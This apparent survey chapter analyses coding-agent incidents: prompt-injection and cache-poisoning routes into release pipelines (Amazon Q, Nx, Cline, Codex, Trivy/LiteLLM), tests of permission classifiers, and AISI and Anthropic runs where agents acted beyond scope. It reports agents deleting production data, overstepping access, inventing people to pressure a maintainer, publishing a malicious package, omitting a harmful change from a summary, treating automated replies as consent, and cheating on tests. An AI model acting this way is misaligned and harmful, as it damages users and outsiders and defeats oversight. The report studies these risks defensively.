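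Like other incident reports, these are a poor guide to how often such damage happens, and people published them for particular reasons. Lemkin was already posting about Replit every few days, and Crane invited reporters to contact him. Amazon published its account only after unnamed sources had spoken to a newspaper. Estimating a rate requires a defined set of sessions. A later section covers the harm rates that Anthropic has published for ordinary use, which are based on such a set.

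Public cases are also skewed towards obvious damage. A developer soon notices a missing database, but may never trace a subtle fault in a billing system to an agent's change. Sudden deletions therefore probably make up a smaller share of agents' errors than of public cases.

An agent's statements are also poor evidence of intent. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this as a confession. Alvim objects that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard can. Even if one rejects that comparison, the statement is weak evidence, because a language model writes its explanation after the event, in response to a question, using the conversation so far. If that conversation contains a broken rule and an angry user, the model is likely to apologize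 and list the rule, whatever led to the action.

The user's questions can also shape an agent's account of what it did. Lemkin asked Replit's agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, which invited it to describe a catastrophe. The agent had also wrongly told him that rollback was impossible, so there is no particular reason to trust its statement that it had "panicked".

The parts of a confession that can be checked can still be useful. A log would show whether the PocketOS agent had opened Railway's documentation before sending the request, and the order in which it searched for the token and chose the volume. Even a complete log would not establish the motive. In all five cases, the destructive step fits an attempt to finish the task, and @IT concludes that the agents did not act from malice, but a misaligned agent that wanted to destroy a database could run the same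 commands and write the same apology.

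## Cases in which outsiders reached release pipelines through coding agents

Outsiders can also exploit the rights that an organisation grants to an agent. Between July 2025 and March 2026, outsiders got unauthorised code into releases of several widely used developer tools, and in November 2026 security researchers described a way to do the same to OpenAI's Codex. In some of these cases a coding agent was the way into the pipeline, and in one the pipeline released the coding agent itself.

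An outsider's prompt injection is part of an exploit because it gives them access that nobody granted them, even though the agent may only be using rights its operator gave it. The table therefore lists what the outsider had to exploit separately from what existing rights already allowed.

| Case | Role of the agent | What needed an exploit | What existing rights supplied | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
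| Amazon Q, July 2025 | The released product | Getting a build system's token | A token that could commit code, and automatic release | One version of an extension with over 900,000 installs; no known damage |
| Nx, August 2025 | A search tool for malware on victims' machines | Stealing the publishing token through a flawed workflow | The agents' access to users' files | Thousands of developers possibly exposed |
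| Cline, February 2026 | The likely way into the pipeline | Prompt injection and a poisoned cache | A shell for an agent that read public text | About 4,000 downloads; low harm |
| Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026 | None in the victims' pipelines | Stealing Trivy's token through a flawed workflow | Trivy's place in pipelines that held publishing tokens | Over 66 npm packages, then LiteLLM and Telnyx on PyPI |
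| Codex, November 2026 | The way into the pipeline | Prompt injection, a sandbox escape and a poisoned cache | An agent that any GitHub user could start | None; researchers' demonstration |

### Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant with an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that builds the extension held a GitHub token with overly broad rights. An outsider used this token to commit code to the extension's public repository, and the pipeline automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. The code contained an instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

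Amazon released the version on 17 July 2025 and replaced it two days later, according to CyberInsider. AWS says that the code reached users but that a syntax error stopped it from running. The person who claimed responsibility said they had made the code defective on purpose, as a warning, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Both statements could be true. Even if the code had worked, the assistant might have refused the instruction or asked the user for permission first.

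SC Media reports more than 964,000 installs, but this total covers the whole period since the extension appeared on Microsoft's marketplace. Version 1.84.0 probably reached fewer machines, and AWS's bulletin does not give a number.

It is less clear how the outsider got the token. In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, they claimed that they had simply submitted a pull request and received administrator credentials "on a silver platter". An AWS spokesperson described to SC Media an attempt to exploit "a known issue in two open source repositories". The outsider therefore seems to have needed an exploit only to get the token. Anyone holding it could commit code, the pipeline released whatever was in the repository, and no reviewer stopped the change. An agent that already held this token could have done the same without an exploit.

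The case also shows why early incident statements need care. On 23 July, AWS said that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change, but in a bulletin updated two days later, it said plainly that the malicious code was in the release. McLaughlin, writing for The Information, argues that if the attacker wanted to test whether Amazon would admit to the problem, Amazon failed.

### Nx and agents on victims' machines

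On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several npm packages for Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software that had 4.6 million weekly downloads at the time. They had used an injection flaw in a GitHub workflow to steal the Nx team's publishing token, according to *S1ngularity*, the team's own account (Strumpflohner). Strumpflohner says the attackers published malicious packages for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says the versions were available for just over five hours. Kurmi estimates that thousands of developers may have been exposed.

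Once installed, the malware searched the machine for keys, tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories. It also checked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to look for sensitive files. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, describe the incident as one of the first documented supply-chain attacks to use agents this way. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares the technique to "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on a machine.

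The agents had no part in the release, and they probably added little to the malware's access. An installation script runs under the user's account, so the malware could already open the same files as the agents. An agent may find secrets that a simple text search would miss, but only if it follows the attackers' prompt.

OpenAI made a similar argument about a different attack, in which NVIDIA researchers built a malicious code library that planted instructions for Codex in a project. According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly increase the risk that a compromised library already poses. That is mostly right about access to the machine, since the library can already run code there, but less convincing about review. In NVIDIA's test, Codex also left the harmful change out of its pull request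 summary, so a reviewer who relied on the summary could have approved the change without noticing it.

### Cline and its issue-sorting agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in code editors or on the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up a pipeline job in which Claude sorted new issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's GitHub page. Claude could run shell commands in this job, and any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, because the maintainers had deliberately removed Anthropic's default limit on who can do so.

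*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, says that the agent could read the code and write to issues on GitHub but could not push changes. The weakness was the cache, where GitHub keeps files that a repository's jobs can reuse to save time. The issue-sorting job shared this cache with the nightly release job, which held Cline's publishing tokens. Someone who steered the agent could use its shell to plant altered files in the cache, and the release job would later load and run them.

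The security researcher Adnan Khan found this route in late December and describes it in his blog post *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan). He reports that Claude Opus 4.5 followed his planted instruction in every attempt on a copy of the repository. He also points out that the tokens for nightly releases could publish the main releases, because the editor marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to one extension. An attacker with a stolen token could therefore have put malware into an extension with five million installs.

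Khan reported the problem on 1 January and tried several times to reach Cline, without success. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. It then tried to revoke its publishing tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm. The team then checked an npm page, which showed no active tokens although the exposed one still worked. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they held working Cline credentials. He told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all of them.

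On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. It was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to Likhith (2026) of StepSecurity. The only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, who rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service.

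Cline had told Khan that a maintainer had to approve its production releases. That requirement applied only within Cline's own pipeline, so the attacker could bypass it by publishing the package directly to npm, which accepted the stolen token as authorization.

The attacker probably came in through the issue-sorting agent. Rizwan presents this as the cause, while Khan calls the agent the most obvious route but could not confirm it. Khan found failed nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February that suggested someone had already poisoned the cache. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test on GitHub and copied it before Khan published his post.

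A misaligned agent in the same job would not have needed the prompt injection, because it already had a shell. It would still have had to poison the cache to get the publishing tokens, because its own permissions did not allow it to publish a release.

### The Codex demonstration

Nine months later, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described a similar route into the npm package for Codex, which users download millions of times a month. Worty and Madder work for Depi, which sells a platform for finding such attack paths. They started from a job in OpenAI's public repository that used Codex to label new issues. The job passed each issue's text to the agent, and any GitHub user could start it.

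These settings were looser than those OpenAI recommends to its customers. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* says that, by default, only users with write access can start the agent. It also advises customers to check public text for hidden instructions and warns that the agent's read-only mode does not protect secrets by itself.

The attack needed more exploits than the one on Cline. The researchers used an issue to steer the agent, escaped from its sandbox and took the job's tokens from the memory of the program running the job. They then described how an attacker could use these tokens to poison the cache of a job with more rights and eventually obtain permission to publish the package.

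Worty and Madder say that they gained control of the publishing pipeline. The Russian news report *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026) gives a more cautious account. Depi ran the commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment, and did not confirm that it could release a malicious version. It also tested the sandbox escape in a mode that lets the agent write to its workspace, while OpenAI's public configuration used read-only mode. GitHub had also restricted use of the cache in June. The demonstration is good evidence that OpenAI exposed an agent to instructions from strangers, but not that those strangers could have published Codex.

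OpenAI fixed the configuration and replaced the agent with a call to a language model that has no tools for running commands. Antipov reports an initial reward of $1,000, with the final amount still under review. There is no sign that anyone tampered with the official package, so users do not need to update it.

Some attacks on coding agents depend much less on the agent's behaviour. TechRadar's *Security experts discover critical flaw in OpenAI's Codex* describes an earlier flaw through which a specially written branch name could run commands and expose GitHub tokens. It was an ordinary software flaw: Codex failed to check the name before using it. OpenAI corrected the check and also limited what the tokens could do and how long they lasted, which reduces the damage from future flaws.

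### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The largest of these cases involved Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security that many teams run in their pipelines. On 27 February 2026, an automated bot called hackerbot-claw opened a pull request in Trivy's repository. According to OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), a badly configured workflow ran the bot's code with access to the repository's secrets. The bot stole a token that worked across Aqua's public repositories. It had attacked seven repositories in total and succeeded in five. No coding agent held any rights in the pipelines that the attackers entered, but OpenSourceMalware describes the bot as an AI agent, so AI may have helped the attacker.

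Aqua replaced its credentials after it discovered the theft, but not all at once, and some of the stolen ones kept working. On 19 March, the criminal group TeamPCP used them to release a malicious version of Trivy. It also changed 76 of the 77 version tags for Trivy's GitHub action to point to malicious code. Any pipeline that selected the action by one of these tags ran that code. Nobody has confirmed whether TeamPCP operated the bot or only benefited from the access the bot had gained, and Wiz treats the two attacks as separate.

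One of the affected pipelines belonged to LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to different AI providers. The pipeline installed Trivy without pinning a version, and LiteLLM's publishing token was available in the same environment. The malicious scanner took the token, and on 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. As with Cline, they bypassed the project's own release pipeline. PyPI blocked the project about three hours after the first version appeared.

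By then, the attackers had also used npm tokens from other pipelines to spread malware to more than 66 packages. On 27 March they published malicious versions of a package from the communications company Telnyx, probably with a token stolen through LiteLLM. These figures don't measure how many machines the malware harmed.

The attackers exploited a known type of flaw to enter Trivy, then relied mostly on valid credentials and other companies' trust in the scanner. OpenSourceMalware notes that no stage needed a new exploit. The case is relevant to coding agents mainly because Trivy ran in jobs where it could reach publishing tokens. A team that runs an agent in such a job gives it the same access, even if the agent's task is only to check the code.

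Coding agents can also increase the number of people who receive a bad release. A researcher discovered the LiteLLM attack when his computer began to fail. He had never chosen to install the library, which came in through a Cursor plugin. The security company Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on developer machines, usually without review, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). Bloom's data came from a few dozen organisations, so the average elsewhere could be quite different.

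### How common the weakness is

Other teams besides Cline and OpenAI have let an agent with tools read public text. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 13,392 workflows that use AI agents, from 10,792 repositories. Its scanner reported 519 possible vulnerabilities, where an outsider's text could reach an agent and affect what the agent or a later step did. The researchers confirmed that 496 were exploitable under their assumptions about the attacker.

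That is fewer than four vulnerabilities for every 100 workflows, although the scanner may have missed others. The count also doesn't show how many of these workflows could lead to a release. An outsider who takes over an agent that can only post comments gains much less than one who reaches a publishing token.

*GitInject* (2026) tested eleven prompt-injection scenarios by running real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. The tests covered agents from four AI providers, and each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one scenario. The most serious attacks relied on the way GitHub's standard step for copying a repository stores its credential. The choice of model was therefore only part of the problem, because the workflow left the credential where the agent could find it. The results show that the attacks can work in the tested configurations, but not how often they would succeed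 elsewhere.

### Safeguards at the registry

At Nx, Cline and LiteLLM, attackers stole a token that let anyone who had it publish to the registry. Trusted publishing replaces that token with a credential that expires within minutes and that only a repository and workflow named by the maintainer can obtain. Nx and Cline switched to it after the attacks, and Nx also began requiring manual approval for every release.

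OpenSourceMalware argues that trusted publishing would have made the token stolen from LiteLLM useless. This is true only if the project also turns off publishing with older tokens, as Plate recommends, because otherwise an attacker who finds an old token can still use it.

A related safeguard is an attestation, a signed record of the source code and pipeline run that produced a release. Cline has included attestations since version 2.4.0. If someone steals a token and publishes from their own computer, the release will not have this record. The missing record can warn users, but only if they, or the tools that install packages for them, check for it.

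Neither safeguard is enough if the attacker controls the pipeline itself. In May 2026, attackers poisoned a cache belonging to TanStack, a group of popular JavaScript packages, and stole the pipeline's temporary publishing credential as soon as it was created. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) reports that the malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal repositories. Some of these repositories held the certificates used to sign OpenAI's apps, including Codex, so OpenAI replaced the certificates as a precaution. Companies that make coding agents depend on the same packages as other developers, and malware in one of those packages could let an attacker reach the agents' users.

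Attestations have the same limit, because they show where a package came from but not whether its code is safe. In August 2026, attackers published ten malicious versions of the tool OpenAPI React Query Codegen, and Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid attestations. If a misaligned agent sabotaged a package through the normal pipeline, that release would have a valid attestation too.

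Trusted publishing also had a flaw. npm identified the approved repository by name, so an outsider could sometimes claim a name the maintainer had abandoned and publish the package from there. Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined monthly downloads. In October 2026, GitHub, which owns npm, announced that the first successful release would tie a package to the repository's permanent identity. It also made unused configurations expire after 48 hours. Help Net Security could not establish whether GitHub had applied the new link to older configurations, and nobody knows whether attackers ever used the flaw.

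A required human approval protects against more of these failures, as long as it comes after the pipeline has finished, as in npm's staged publishing. The approver still has to notice that something is wrong.

### Limiting agents that read public text

Registry safeguards do not stop strangers from steering an agent. Rizwan compares Cline's mistake to giving every GitHub user shell access. Cline removed its issue-sorting agent and says any replacement will have read-only access and no shell. OpenAI's replacement follows the same principle. A model that sorts issues needs to read the text and return a label. A fixed script can then check and apply the label. If the model has no other tools or secrets, a successful prompt injection can do little more than produce the wrong label.

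This is harder for agents that fix reported bugs, because they need to edit and run code. A team can still run such an agent in a job that has no credentials for publishing releases, and require a person to review its changes. These measures would also limit what a misaligned agent could do.

GitHub has also changed some of its defaults. In its 2026 security plan, it observed that attackers were increasingly targeting pipelines as well as the software they build (GitHub, 2026). In June, it released a version of its standard copying step that refuses common forms of the workflow pattern that exposed Trivy's secrets (GitHub, 2026). Later that month, it gave jobs that outsiders can start read-only access to the main branch's cache (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This should block the route from Cline's issue-sorting agent to its release job.

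The cache restriction depends on who can start a job, regardless of whether the job contains an agent. Jobs that run on a timer or after a push to the main branch can still write to the shared cache by default. An agent in one of these jobs could therefore plant files that a release job later loads, whether it acted on its own or followed instructions in an issue it had read. GitHub now lets teams restrict cache access for individual jobs, but they have to turn that setting on.

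## Experiments on agents with access and on the checks meant to stop them

Narrow credentials and network limits restrict what an agent can reach. A team can also have a person or a second model check each action before the agent takes it. Experiments can measure how many harmful actions these checks catch, and how often agents do something harmful that nobody asked for. Incident reports can't show how often that happens because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

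### People and a classifier judge the same commands

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

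The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of the commands the classifier blocked, and they refused only six that it allowed. These counts imply that 110 commands, about a tenth, got past both. If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the share caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

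The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Habit is the most likely explanation, but people who approve without reading also get through prompts faster, so they may have made up more of the group that reached 50 prompts. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt.

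Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. This may have made them less careful than a developer would be at work, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The planted commands were dangerous whatever the user wanted, so the classifier didn't have to infer the user's intent. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the study, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

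Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, particularly those about prompt injection.

The 13.6% figure is also a poor guide to how well people review pull requests or approve deployments, because those reviewers make fewer decisions, usually about code they are responsible for. If people pay less attention with every prompt, a team has good reason to limit other prompts so that reviewers pay attention to these decisions.

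### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of check in customers' sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. On the severity scale, 7 meant damage to production and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

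In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic found a lower share in auto mode at every severity level it tested.

Both figures come only from flagged sessions, so neither is a rate for ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The Gusto engineer, for example, switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if both checks work equally well. Many users have also written broad allow-rules, so some harmful commands in manual sessions may have run without a prompt.

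In the flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was 2.6 times as common under manual approval as under the classifier. The gap was much larger in the tester study, where people missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier. Harmful actions in real work may often be less obvious than the planted commands, which would reduce the classifier's advantage.

Two examples from Anthropic's staff illustrate such actions. In one, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. In the other, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode's classifier stopped both actions. Anthropic picked these examples to show the classifier working, but in both, the agent went far beyond an ordinary request without any outsider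 steering it.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic also arranged tests by two outside organisations. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to see which ones the classifier would miss. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

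Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks turned off, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode's classifier adds.

The difference was larger for Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Full access also removes Codex's sandbox, so the reviewing model may not account for the whole difference. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

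### Vague requests and the 81% miss rate

Auto mode did far worse on AmPermBench, which tests what the classifier does when it is unclear how much the user has authorised. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich created the benchmark, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises their method and results.

The benchmark has 128 scenarios based on four operations tasks: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. Each task comes in 32 versions, which differ in how precisely the request names its target, how much the action could affect and how risky the environment is. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, produced 253 actions. A Claude Opus model judged whether auto mode should have allowed each one, and people checked its judgements.

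Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, or 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. Some of the misses occurred because auto mode allows file edits inside the project without running the classifier. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and the published counts imply that 51 of them were unsafe, which is less than half of the misses. The classifier checked the other 91 unsafe actions and missed 64 of them, or 70.3%.

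| Reviewer and test | What the reviewer had to judge | Share of harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Testers in Anthropic's study | Clearly dangerous commands | 86.4% |
| Auto mode in the same study | The same commands | 11% |
| Auto mode against Apollo's attacks, after changes | Synthetic attacks | 7% |
| Auto mode in an earlier Anthropic test | Real actions that went beyond the request | 17% |
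| Auto mode on AmPermBench, reviewed actions only | Actions after an ambiguous request | 70.3% |
| Auto mode on AmPermBench, all actions | The same, with file edits included | 81.0% |

The results differ mainly because some tests use commands that are dangerous whatever the user intended, such as wiping a disk, while others use commands that are acceptable only if they match what the user meant. Deleting ten branches, for example, may be right or wrong depending on which branches the user had in mind, and a vague request may not make that clear. The classifier seems to rely partly on how drastic an action looks. It missed 94.4% of the unsafe actions that affected a single object and 77.6% of those that selected a broader group. It wrongly blocked 34.8% of acceptable actions in the riskier environments, compared with 9.2% in the safer ones.

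Anthropic's earlier figure of 17% is the closest comparison because it also covers actions that exceeded a request. But it comes from real cases that someone had already recognised as problems, so they may have been clearer than the cases in AmPermBench, which are ambiguous by design. Reasonable people could disagree with some of AmPermBench's judgements. The benchmark also appears to have tested an earlier version of auto mode than Anthropic's August study did. The 81% is therefore not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in everyday use. It also does not show that people would do better, because the summary gives no human result for the same scenarios.

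The classifier's verdict also depends heavily on what the user has said. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unnecessary privilege different defences leave open, had Claude Code propose actions the researchers had chosen and recorded auto mode's decisions. When the user had asked for the action, auto mode allowed it in every case tested. This makes sense if users understand what they are asking for, but at DataTalks.Club, Grigorev accepted a destroy command without realising that it now covered his production systems. A classifier that follows the user's stated wishes might well have allowed that command.

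A team can therefore expect auto mode to catch most obviously destructive commands. The team has much less reason to expect the classifier to catch an agent giving a service slightly more access than the task needs, particularly if the agent does so by editing a permissions file.

### The UK institute's 122 runs in July

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has produced the most direct evidence that agents sometimes take harmful steps unasked. It found the first of this evidence by accident in July 2026, while comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking activity, to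 measure what the models could do without them.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. A review found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

The shares are only a rough guide because the trials were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions included reusing a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left exposed.

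In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented people to press one maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and tried to get other AI coding tools to run its code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

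The agent had no write access to the project, so the maintainer's refusal alone was enough to keep its code out. This is consistent with the poor results in Anthropic's study, because the maintainer was judging a single proposal from strangers, while the testers were answering a long series of prompts about code that wasn't theirs.

AISI concludes that the agents did these things to complete the task. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents either to deceive anyone or not to. AISI had previously thought that models with safety training did not need an instruction against deception.

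AISI chose the agent's goal, but did not choose deceiving a maintainer as a way to reach it. The runs are therefore better evidence about the means an agent will use than about whether it has goals of its own. This distinction would have mattered little to the maintainer if the code had got in.

Willison found the attacks on outside targets "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given an open internet connection to agents built to attack things and had turned off the filters. That is a fair criticism of the set-up, but it explains the deception less well, since an agent can look for technical weaknesses without inventing people to mislead a volunteer. AISI says it had never before seen a model target real people with social engineering.

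### A package that ran on 15 systems

Anthropic found that a harmful release did reach real machines in one of its own tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

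In one of them, Mythos 5 had to find hidden information in a fictional company's network. A document there told the company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on the real PyPI. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later. One was a security company's scanner, which automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent back some of the security company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter more of that company's systems.

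Mythos 5 did not need to exploit a flaw in PyPI to publish the package, because anyone can register an account and upload something under an unused name. The package was new and had no existing users, so the 15 systems are a poor guide to how far a bad release of an established package would spread. They do show that some machines will run a package from an unknown publisher within an hour. Anthropic describes credentials being stolen from only one of the 15.

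Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded from weak evidence, such as the systems' 2026 date, that everything was simulated, and never reconsidered.

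Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. It also says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. Mythos 5's false belief is a good explanation for its behaviour, but it doesn't explain every case. In four runs, the older model Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that three incidents are too few to establish that they do.

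Anthropic selected the 141,006 runs because Claude could have obtained internet access in them, but it may not have done so in most of them, so six out of 141,006 isn't a rate of misbehaviour either. In a later and more informative search, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. It found the same three incidents and a fourth, but no others of similar or worse severity. Intrusions this serious therefore seem to have been very rare in Anthropic's tests, at least among those Claude could recognise.

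### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

After July, AISI built an evaluation to measure how often models would attempt such attacks, without putting real people or systems at risk. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes the test. AISI gave the model a difficult cybersecurity challenge in a simulated environment that also contained unrelated open-source projects, and recorded whether the model attacked those projects. AISI ran the test before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, again with the cyber classifiers off.

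Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra's methods resembled those Mythos 5 used in July. They included fake identities, comments disputing accurate security reviews and malicious additions to open-source code.

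AISI then narrowed the instructions to permit attacks only on a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. This is stronger evidence than the July incident because a missing instruction cannot explain it.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models' failure to ask was hardly better, but the result is a warning to teams that leave agents to work alone that an agent may take a stock reply as consent. Claude Code avoids this problem in non-interactive runs because, by default, it refuses actions that would need permission.

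The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% probably reflects ability as well as willingness. These figures count only completed supply-chain attacks, so a less skilled model that was equally willing would score lower. But AISI also found that Astra took unsanctioned actions of all kinds more often than the older models.

Simulation awareness is the main limit on the result. A model that detects a simulation may take more liberties because nothing is real, or behave better because someone is watching. AISI believes this awareness may have driven some of Astra's attacks, which would make 29.2% too high for a real setting. But it thinks Astra might still attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

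A single type of challenge could also give a misleading rate. In a follow-up to the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI used 100 varied simulated scenarios, each built around a cybersecurity challenge, to test whether a model would launch a supply-chain attack on uninvolved outsiders.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for presenting Astra as far better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol and leaving out the independent findings, which OpenAI did include in the longer system card. The announcement and the findings could both be accurate, because a model may keep to its limits more often than another across many kinds of task and still break them more often on hard hacking challenges. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System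 Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### From tests without safeguards to ordinary use

Tests with safeguards off are designed to show what a model can do and may try to do, but they cannot show how often it would cause harm in a product. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, and AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block what Astra did. Anthropic does not report a rerun with the safeguards on, so its claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

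The task matters at least as much as the filters. AISI and Anthropic had asked their agents to break into something, so the agents were already attacking when they went out of scope. A coding agent fixing a failing test has not been asked to attack anything, and its rate of supply-chain attacks is very likely far below 29.2%. But agents have also gone out of scope to finish routine tasks, including the PocketOS agent and the Claude session that chose an administrator role when asked for read-only billing access.

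AISI has found cheating in every model it has tested, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counts it as cheating when a model pursues its goal by doing something that is outside the task's scope or that the instructions expressly forbid. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 12.6% of tests. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes that no cheating went undetected in its published results. It also warns that more capable models may find unforeseen ways to cheat or put more effort into hiding them.

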